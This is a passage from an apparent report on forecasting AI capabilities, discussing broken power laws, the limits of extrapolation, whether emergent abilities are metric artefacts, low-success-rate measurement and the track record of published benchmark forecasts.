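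This is slightly more hopeful than the result for a single quantity. The condition depends on the shortest distance to the line, so a developer might approach the line from whichever direction is cheapest, for instance by training small models for longer. That would work only if the break also appears in small models. The researchers demonstrated their result on one artificial task, and a dangerous ability may require a large model no matter how long a small one is trained.

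Where the curve for one task breaks may also be a poor guide to where the curve for another will. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports how well networks learned to predict the behaviour of simple physical systems. In an experiment on a motor, the curve passed through a flat stretch and a short burst of progress, then continued smoothly from about 8,000 to 64,000 data points. With a different network on a spring system, the curve broke at about 10,000. The paper concludes that such curves can be used for prediction, but warns that breaks may come at relatively large dataset sizes.

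### Exact data and finite data

The failure of the noiseless simulation is mathematically surprising. The broken power law is an analytic function, meaning that around every positive *x* it equals a convergent power series. The exact values of such a function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere, so exact knowledge of the curve before a break would be enough to determine the break.

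That guarantee disappears if the values contain any error. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that approximate values on one region, however accurate, place no limit on an analytic function's values elsewhere. For any tolerance and any chosen value, there is a polynomial that stays within that tolerance of zero over the data and equals the chosen value at the point being predicted. Adding that polynomial to the true curve gives another curve that fits the data about as well but differs from the true curve by the chosen value at that point.

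Some limits return if one assumes that the function stays bounded over a wider region. For evenly spaced measurements with errors no larger than ε, *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) shows that the best achievable worst-case error is roughly ε to the power α. The exponent α falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at a finite distance beyond it, where more accurate measurements no longer reduce the worst-case error. Beyond a certain number, extra measurements help only if their errors are independent and average out.

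For a broken power law, this distance depends on *f*. The formula breaks down at certain complex values of log *x*, the nearest of which lie π*f* from the break. Suppose the measurements cover a hundredfold range of compute and end at half the break's scale. With *f* = 1, extrapolation is stable up to 5.4 times the break's scale. With *f* = 0.3 the limit is 1.3 times, and with *f* = 0.1 it is just 4 percent past the break. In that last case α is only about 0.03 at the break, so improving the measurements from an accuracy of 1 percent to the roughly 16 digits of ordinary computer arithmetic would cut the worst-case error there by little more than half.

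These limits apply to a forecaster who assumes only that the curve is smooth. A forecaster who makes the much stronger assumption that the curve is a broken power law with a known number of breaks could in principle recover its constants from a modest number of exact scores. The failure below 415 examples therefore arises because the computer stores each score to a limited number of digits, and the fitting routine has to find a trace of the break that is tiny compared with the score. The paper's first implication is best read as a practical limit rather than a theorem.

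This distinction is of little practical help, because nobody knows the number of breaks in advance. A further break at twice the largest tested scale, with a slope change of 10 and *f* = 0.02, would change the last score by less than two parts in 10¹⁶, which ordinary computer arithmetic can barely register. A still smaller *f* could make the change undetectable at any given precision, so a finite set of scores can never rule out another break.

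A straight line can still rule out some breaks if the developer assumes a minimum value of *f*. If the first segment is again known, the noise is 0.02 and the slope changes by at least 1, one run on the old line is evidence, at two standard errors, against a break with *f* = 1 within the next 24-fold increase in compute. The range shrinks to a 1.8-fold increase for *f* = 0.3 and a 7 percent increase for *f* = 0.1. A hundred runs would extend the range for *f* = 0.1 only to 38 percent.

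### Forecasts that depend on a prior

Because scores from before a break fit many possible curves, a forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Bayesian methods state these assumptions as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible curves before any scores are available. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* gives an example in which all the scores so far lie on a flat stretch. The model may have reached its limit, or it may be about to improve sharply. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, so the prior alone determines their relative probability.

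The paper's network was trained on synthetic curves drawn from such a prior. It received only the early part of each curve and learned to assign probabilities to the later scores. After enough examples, the network approximates the forecast that Bayes' rule would give under that prior. It can then produce a range for a real curve in a single step.

The prior includes curves with up to three breaks. But when a synthetic curve fell throughout, the researchers hid only points after its last break, so the network was never trained on a falling error curve that broke again after the visible data ended. The researchers considered such breaks too hard to predict, because "almost anything could happen", and expected that including them would make the forecasts too uncertain and less accurate. They treated rising curves differently, since experience suggests that an error that rises with scale will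 eventually fall again.

This may be a sensible choice for a developer deciding how much to spend on training. For safety, it leaves out the event that matters, and the network's ranges are too narrow whenever an unseen break is possible. In the paper's double descent example, when the visible data ended during the first fall in error, the network predicted that the error would keep falling and missed the coming rise. The researchers described the rise as inherently difficult to predict.

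The network was also tested for calibration. A calibrated forecaster's 80 percent ranges contain the true value 80 percent of the time. The network was the best or second-best calibrated method on every group of curves, but its mean squared error still ranged from 0.051 on image tasks to 0.115 on language tasks, or typical gaps of about 23 and 34 percentage points between stated confidence and observed frequency. A stated range of 80 or 90 percent therefore needs checking against past forecasts before anyone relies on it.

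The forecasting network of Hu and colleagues can learn from real training runs how often curves bend and in what ways, so it needs no hand-made prior. Real runs are a better basis than curves invented by researchers, but the network works for a new model only if that model's breaks resemble earlier ones.

### What an honest interval looks like

Forecasters usually surround the extended line with a band that widens gradually with distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives an example of a 90 percent band and states that it depends on the assumed floor and on the power law continuing to hold. The band therefore covers errors in estimating the line but not the chance that the curve will leave it, and a safety framework has to consider both.

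A sound interval has to combine the two. Suppose a developer estimates from other curves that a sharp break has a 10 percent chance of occurring in each doubling of compute, and that any such break would increase the slope by 1. For simplicity, this example ignores the uncertainty in the line itself and assumes at most one break. One doubling ahead, a 90 percent interval for the error runs from about 70 to 100 percent of the line's prediction. Four doublings ahead, it runs from about 9 to 100 percent. The second interval is very lopsided because the single most likely outcome, with a probability of 66 percent, is that the curve stays on the line, at the interval's upper end.

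If the developer instead puts the chance of a break at 1 percent per doubling, the probability of one within four doublings is only 4 percent. The 90 percent interval then shrinks to the line, even though the possible breaks are just as large as before. A developer should therefore report the chance of a break, and the evidence for it, separately from the range. If the break is sharp, the developer's own scores from before it can hardly help in choosing between 1 percent and 10 percent, since both assumptions predict nearly identical scores so far.

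## How the choice of metric hides or reveals a break

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Different metrics applied to the same outputs can produce curves of different shapes. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that the choice of metric explains most reported cases of emergence. If they were right, a developer worried about a hidden break might only need a better metric.

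### How exact match makes a steady gain look sudden

Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose a correct answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match, a common metric, gives one point if the whole answer is right and zero otherwise, so the average score is *p*ᴸ. With *L* = 50, a model with *p* = 0.90 scores 0.5 percent and one with *p* = 0.99 scores about 60 percent. Increasing *p* by 10 percent therefore raises the score more than a hundredfold.

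Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) assume in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the loss on each token falls as a power law as models grow. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1. The exact-match score on an answer of *L* tokens is e^(−L × loss). In the made-up example below, *L* is 50 and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

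| Compute | Loss per token | *p* | Wrong tokens out of 50 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 16.5 | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 9.1 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 0.988 | 0.6 | 54% |

The loss follows a power law without a break, and the number of wrong tokens falls by a little under half at each step. Yet the exact-match scores stay at zero and then climb fast, which makes them look like an emergent ability, although nothing special happens to the model at 100 units.

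The exact-match column still follows a regular pattern. The negative logarithm of each score is 50 times the loss, which is again a power law, so plotting log(−log score) against log compute gives a straight line. Anyone able to measure the tiny scores at 1 and 10 units of compute could have forecast the rest.

### Testing the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. With a larger test set, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer,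 as *p*ᴸ predicts.

They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. Finally, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a suitable metric. They knew of no earlier reports of emergence in such networks.

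Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022. They scored three BIG-Bench tasks with every metric the collection offered for them, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under each one. They concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jump. But a metric can give partial credit and still distort the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues list one version of ROUGE, a partial-credit metric that compares wording, among the metrics that showed possible emergence.

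Token edit distance can also mislead. If the right answer is 9,127, then 4,127 is one edit away but wrong by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested the metric on unscrambling words, where exact match shows emergence. Edit distance improved at small scales and then levelled off. A smooth curve is useful only if it follows the ability in question, and edit distance mostly didn't on this task, since it hardly separated hard questions from easy ones and tracked exact match poorly.

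### Tasks that stay at chance under continuous metrics

The mirage argument depends on models improving steadily even while their scores stay flat. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks where this seems false. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

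On eight of the twelve datasets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores for models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually climbed. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

To rule out an artefact of the metric, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right option. This continuous measure also showed no real gain until the loss neared 2.2. However, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, improved earlier. This seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found that emergence in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they used the Brier score.

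Du and colleagues reply that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts 100 percent on A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that always puts 25 percent on each letter scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 therefore shows knowledge, and the models did not score below that until the loss reached the threshold. Du and colleagues also reexamined the LaMDA results and, assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options, found that only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown.

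This counterexample is stronger for MMLU than for the mathematics problems. The MMLU split used has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25 percent is only about 0.4 percentage points, and any hidden gain in accuracy before the threshold must have been small. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation either, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. For the mathematics problems, Du and colleagues tried no continuous metric, and *p*ᴸ should apply best to problems that need a chain of correct steps.

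The mirage argument holds for arithmetic but not in general. A finer metric would have given a developer advance notice of GPT-3's gains in addition. On the exam questions, neither accuracy nor the probability of the right answer was informative until the improvement began. A loss of 2.2 cannot serve as a general alarm either, because loss values depend on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

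*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), also finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Jumps remain, for instance, where runs with different random seeds split into those that have the ability and those that lack it.

### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues found that loss on the right answers improved while the scores stayed flat. On a multiple-choice test, one explanation is that the model was also giving more probability to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it calculated how closely the score followed training compute across the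 models in a family.

The calculation of accuracy goes through several steps:

1. The model assigns a log probability to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Exponentiating gives an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the offered options gives the right answer's share among them.
4. The question scores 1 if that share is the largest, and 0 otherwise.

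On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability in step 1 was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Step 2 leaves rank correlations unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. After step 3, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40 percent of questions, and step 4 lowered that share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. For each of three kinds of correlation, the full ordering of the steps, from highest correlation to lowest, held in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

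The score becomes harder to predict at step 3, where the probabilities of the wrong options start to affect it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. The same thing can happen as a model grows. If the right answer's probability rises from 2 to 4 percent while one wrong option's rises from 1 to 5 percent, the loss on the right answer improves but the model switches to the wrong answer.

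Shifts of probability from one wrong option to another need not cancel out over many questions. A shift changes the score only if one of those options was nearly as probable as the right answer, so gains and losses don't offset each other in any regular way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

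The Brier score did little to make performance easier to forecast, since it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. In 2023, using this smoother metric had made emergent jumps disappear from the curves. A metric can therefore remove a jump from a curve and still leave the curve hard to forecast.

### What a score of zero means

Even the right metric needs enough attempts to detect a low success rate. On a test with 100 questions and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent. With the figures in the table above, the score would almost certainly be zero at 1 and 10 units of compute, and would be zero about half the time at 100 units. To the developer, the ability would seem to appear suddenly between 100 and 1,000 units.

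A score of zero still puts an upper limit on the true success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successes, the 95 percent upper bound on *q* is therefore about 3 percent after 100 attempts and 0.3 percent after 1,000.

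In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in perhaps half a percent of its attempts. At that rate, a test of 50 attempts would have had a 78 percent chance of finding no working exploit, and an evaluator could have reported that the model lacked the ability altogether. Reporting the upper bound on the success rate, 6 percent, would have been much less reassuring.

The bound also assumes that the tested attempts resemble those an attacker would make. A hundred tries with a poor prompt can bound the success rate only for that prompt, and an attacker may have a better one.

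### Sampling until something passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a way to measure very small success rates. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until *r* attempts have passed. The score is *r*/*K*, where *K* is the total number of attempts. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped at 10,000 or 100,000 attempts if fewer than *r* had passed.

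They trained models of seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and measured success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. These rates rose steadily with size. On one programming problem, the three smallest models never passed, and the next three passed 0.06, 0.19 and 0.81 percent of the time. With one attempt each, all six would very probably have scored zero. On a programming test and two other tasks, log(−log score) plotted against the logarithm of model size was close to a straight line, as in the made-up example, so they could forecast the largest model's score.

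These scores can overstate a model's ability. With *r* = 1, an early lucky pass gives a very high score, and when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times the true rate. With *r* = 2, it is still about twice the true rate. Models can also pass without having the ability being tested. In a task of guessing films from emoji, some titles were common words such as "it", which models of every size produced by accident. Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 questions for that reason. The method does not work on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing passes a quarter of the time and hides the small differences.

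A more serious limit appeared on eight tasks that required models to pick up odd patterns from examples, such as rewriting dates in an unusual format. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, Hu and colleagues could measure every model, and the line became steeper as models grew, which they call accelerated emergence.

Multi-step reasoning does not explain why these lines got steeper. If every step's success rate follows the straight-line rule, then −log of the overall success rate is a sum of power laws. This sum falls quickly at first, while the fast-improving steps get better, and more slowly once the slowest-improving step dominates, so a chain of steps should make the line flatter.

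Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain two methods of solving a task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster. When it overtakes the other, the slope changes. This break would be real and would appear even under a metric with unlimited resolution, and scores from well before the crossover would reflect only the method that started out better. A formula with two methods fitted the curves better than a straight line, but it also has more constants. Each task had only 20 questions, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that finer measurement alone will make every curve predictable.

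Measuring a low success rate also takes many attempts. Seeing one success at a rate of *q* takes 1/*q* attempts on average, and a 95 percent chance of seeing one takes about 3/*q*. The model at 10 units in the table would need about 66,000 attempts, and the model at 1 unit about 1.5 billion. On a programming test with 164 problems, a cap of 10,000 attempts per problem allows up to 1.6 million programs for each model. That is feasible when the programs are short and a computer can check them. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build its browser attack, and 10,000 attempts of that length would add up to 33 years of running time. A laboratory procedure in biology may have no automatic check.

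### From a smooth measure to task success

A developer who finds a smooth metric, such as token edit distance, and can forecast it well must still convert the forecast into a success rate, because harm depends on whether the model completes the task. The natural way to estimate that conversion is from models that sometimes succeed, but no such models exist for a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared.

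A developer can correctly forecast how accurate a model will be on each step of a task and still not know how often it will complete the whole task. Suppose every step must go right, and the developer does not know how many steps there are. Today's model gets each step right with probability 0.90, and the developer correctly forecasts 0.99 for the next model. Today's model has failed all 100 attempts at the whole task, so its success rate is probably below 3 percent. The task therefore probably has at least 34 steps, because 0.9³⁴ is the first power of 0.9 below 3 percent. The next model will succeed 71 percent of the time if there are 34 steps, but less than 1 percent of the time if there are 500.

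Even though the forecast of the smooth measure was perfect, the forecast of the danger ranges from almost zero to 71 percent. Testing a hundred times as much narrows this range only a little. After 10,000 failures, the minimum task length rises to 77 steps and the top of the range falls to 46 percent.

The assumption of independent errors adds further doubt. A model that gets 90 percent of tokens right in 50-token answers could have an exact-match score anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly five errors, to 90 percent, if all the errors fall in one answer out of ten. The 0.5 percent from *p*ᴸ lies within this range, but the average number of errors does not determine where a real model falls.

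Measuring the probability of a known solution can underestimate a model's ability because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a task usually has more than one solution. The model's chance of writing out one particular exploit is only a lower limit on its chance of breaking in, so a low number doesn't rule out success by another route.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, offer a partial way to predict benchmark scores from token-level measures. They feed a model the text of an expert's solution and record how well it would have predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well when given the text before them. They compute 80 measures from these records and use tasks with known scores to learn how to combine them. They tested this on 18 models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics,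 science, programming and professional knowledge. On benchmarks left out of the learning, the combined measure's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

This is a clear improvement on loss, and it gives information even on tasks that all the models fail. But a ranking of two models on a task doesn't show whether either can do it. The model also sees each step with all the earlier steps already correct, whereas a model working alone has to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, the method requires an expert's worked solution, and none exists for devising a new kind of attack, which is part of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

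Resolving the argument about emergence therefore tells us less about safety than it might appear to. An exploit usually works only if every part of it works, so the leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may have come from a modest, steady gain in the reliability of each part. If so, the break was an artefact of counting complete exploits. But attackers need complete exploits, so the danger rose just as suddenly.

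### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Task success can mean answering correctly on a single try or doing so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures both with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts would succeed on all four 89 percent of the time.

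Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. These gaps partly reflect how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Of the remaining errors, 73 percent involved visual perception.

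The relevant measure of success depends on the route to harm. An attacker who can run a model many times and check the results needs only one success. At a success rate of 5 percent, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4 percent chance of at least one. An operation that fails at the first mistake, for example because the mistake alerts the defenders, needs the model to succeed at every stage. A model with a 5 percent success rate at each stage would complete four independent stages in a row about six times in a million.

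A capability threshold that only names a task doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to cross it. One evaluator could count a single success in 100 attempts, while another could require a 50% success rate, so one could report the crossing several models before the other.

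## How forecasts from smaller models have turned out

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tried to predict a model's score on particular tasks from the scores of smaller or earlier models. How much a successful forecast matters for safety depends on whether any of those earlier models already scored above chance. If some did, the forecaster only has to predict how scores will keep rising, which is easier than predicting from chance-level scores whether they will rise at all. A developer waiting for a dangerous ability to appear faces the harder problem, but nearly all published forecasts start with models that have already begun to improve.

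### Filling gaps in BIG-Bench

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 scores from BIG-Bench, covering 51 models from six families on 313 tasks. They trained several predictors, including a small neural network, to estimate a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid a random tenth of the scores, the network's typical error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its R² was 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

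Tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent were hardly harder to predict than other tasks, with an R² of 0.94. One group of arithmetic tasks known for sudden jumps was among the most predictable. But the predictor's training data probably already included the jumps, so these results may not show that emergence can be forecast. For example, when it predicted a model's score with two examples in the prompt, the data could include the same model's scores with one example and with three. Ye and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and they expect jumps to remain hard to predict without such neighbouring results.

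They also tried hiding the largest model of a family altogether. For the largest GPT-3 model, the typical error rose to 0.13 and R² fell to 0.70. For the largest PaLM model, the error was 0.27 and R² was just 0.15. PaLM was probably harder to predict because no other model in the data was as large, whereas the data still contained larger models from other families when GPT-3 was hidden.

A few measurements of PaLM itself improved the predictions a great deal. R² rose to 0.57 when Ye and colleagues used a tenth of PaLM's scores only to choose between versions of the predictor, and to 0.68 when they trained the predictor on those scores. This is a reason for developers to test a new model on some tasks early instead of relying on a forecast made without any of its scores.

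The predictor also raised false alarms. When Ye and colleagues hid all of a family's scores on a task, the network in several cases forecast an emergent rise that never came. They call overestimation a common mistake, but caution that they chose these examples for their low R², which drops steeply when a predictor overestimates scores that barely vary. The examples therefore show that false alarms happen, but can't be used to estimate how often. In a safety framework, each false alarm would cause an unnecessary delay, and after several, staff might stop taking the forecasts seriously.

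### Pooling many public models

Jumps can look sudden simply because a model family has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled in the curve with models from other families. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on a set of standard benchmarks.
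2. Reduce each model's scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums that preserve most of the differences between models. Three numbers preserve about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone nearly 80 percent.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a weighted sum of the three numbers into a score on the task of interest.

Within most model families, the first number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so a single curve against compute fits the pooled data badly.

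Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks they used a quarter of the original compute limit, because too many of the fitted models had nearly perfect scores. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, with far smaller errors than curves based on training compute. On tests of models working as agents, curves fitted to weaker models also accurately predicted the score of GPT-4, which was more than 10 percent ahead of those models.

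The best evidence comes from Ruan and colleagues, who published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, and the curves could not have been tuned to fit these models, which did not exist when the curves were published.

However, the method does not forecast a rise from models that are all guessing. On some tasks the fitted models scored only slightly above chance, but pooling provided enough of these low scores to show the shape of the curve. The prediction also uses the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. A developer can therefore use the method to predict how an existing model will probably do on an expensive test, given its results on cheap ones. To forecast the performance of a model it has not yet trained, the developer would first have to extrapolate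 the benchmark scores, which adds another source of error.

These four tasks may not be typical. Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably, according to Patel and colleagues. Some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues in arguing that no single simple formula covers all of these cases.

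### From 1 billion parameters to 13 billion

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how forecast errors vary across 30 benchmarks. They used models of up to about 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each benchmark, they forecast the loss and then converted it into a score. They repeated the forecasts with bits per byte, a continuous measure of how little probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The errors below are percentages of the true value.

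| Benchmark | Error in the usual score | Error in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Average score on all 30 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

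The error for the average score is small partly because errors on individual tasks can cancel out, which doesn't help a developer worried about one dangerous ability. The forecasts did worst on mathematics and programming, where a model has to write out its answer and the smallest models may be unable to do the task at all. The GSM8K forecast missed by well over a third, though of these studies' results it probably comes closest to predicting a rise before it begins.

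Using bits per byte reduced the forecast error on 73 percent of the benchmarks but made it much larger on SQuAD. As with any smooth measure, the developer must still convert the forecast into a success rate.

Some of the forecast error comes from noise in the score being forecast. Heineman and colleagues measured how much the 13B model's score varied across 30 copies saved near the end of training. Forecast errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the score varied more, with a correlation of 0.65. If a score typically varies by 3 percent from one saved copy to the next, a forecast that misses by 1 percent was partly lucky. Averaging the scores of the small models' last few saved copies reduced the noise and improved the forecasts on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

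### Forecasts within one training run

A developer can also forecast a model's performance at the end of a training run from the beginning of the run, which would leave time to stop or add safeguards. The forecasting network of Hu and colleagues uses data from the first 20 percent of a run to predict task accuracy over the rest. They trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested it on other runs, including some of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

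Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points. An S-shaped curve had an error of 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also did well on 13 tasks they left out of its training.

These errors are small partly because the scores did not vary much. On MMLU, guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. The network reduced the error much more on HellaSwag, from 6.6 points to 0.5, but only from 7.0 to 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Given two runs, the network picked the one that would end with the higher score 77 percent of the time.

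The network's 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the true scores, so they were nearly the right width overall, but they could still have been too narrow at a break. If scores jumped in only 2 percent of cases, the ranges could miss every jump and still contain close to 80 percent of the true scores.

Patel and colleagues made a longer forecast with their measures of how well a model predicts an expert's solution. They took saved copies of OLMo 3 7B from the first 80,000 training steps and fitted curves linking one of these measures to accuracy on each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the curves to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on the number of steps.

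The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided the largest errors. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early data closely, with R² above 0.9. The loss-based curve missed the final score by 9 points and the new method's curve missed it by 0.3, so a close fit to early data was little help in choosing which forecast to trust.

A real forecast of this kind also requires predicting the measure itself. Patel and colleagues extrapolated it separately, on harder benchmarks, to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 percent of the measure's range. They did not test whether the same regularity holds across model sizes or whether it can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks. Both teams forecast accuracy only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, whereas an exploit or a laboratory plan has to be written from scratch. Heineman and colleagues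 had their largest errors on tasks where the model has to write its own answer.

### Forecasts for later models

All these forecasts are for models with more compute or more training. A developer may also want to know what the next generation of models will do with the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using several thousand open models that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve showing the score that only 2 percent of models with a given amount of compute should exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, that score was 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

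The curve was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next three months. The test covered only amounts of compute already seen in the first period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Since only 2 percent of models were meant to be above the curve, an error of that size could mean that none were, or twice as many as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

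Zhang and colleagues then evaluated 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still mostly marked the upper limit, except on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where the limit kept rising. They estimate that the attainable score on those problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end, and on MMLU-Pro from 15 to 52 percent. This comparison holds the number of parameters fixed but not compute, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

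A developer that plotted mathematics scores against model size at the start of this period could not have predicted the later scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training method would show up as an unexpectedly large number of models above the old curve. A developer can therefore detect such a change from the curve only after the stronger models exist.

### Which forecasts came before the rise

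The table sets each forecast's error beside how much of the rise its makers could already see.

| Forecast | How far ahead | Was the rise visible in the fitted data? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, random scores hidden | Gaps between known scores | Yes | 5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three months, at the same compute | Yes | Coverage within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |
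| Hu and colleagues | The last 80% of a run | Usually, at least in other models' runs | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times as many steps | Probably, on most tasks | 2.4 points |
| Ruan and colleagues, emergent tasks | From 7 billion to 405 billion parameters | Yes, but only just | Small |
| Ye and colleagues, largest PaLM hidden | About 8 times the parameters | On some tasks | 27 points |
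| Heineman and colleagues, GSM8K | 13 times the parameters | Little or not at all | 39% of the true score |

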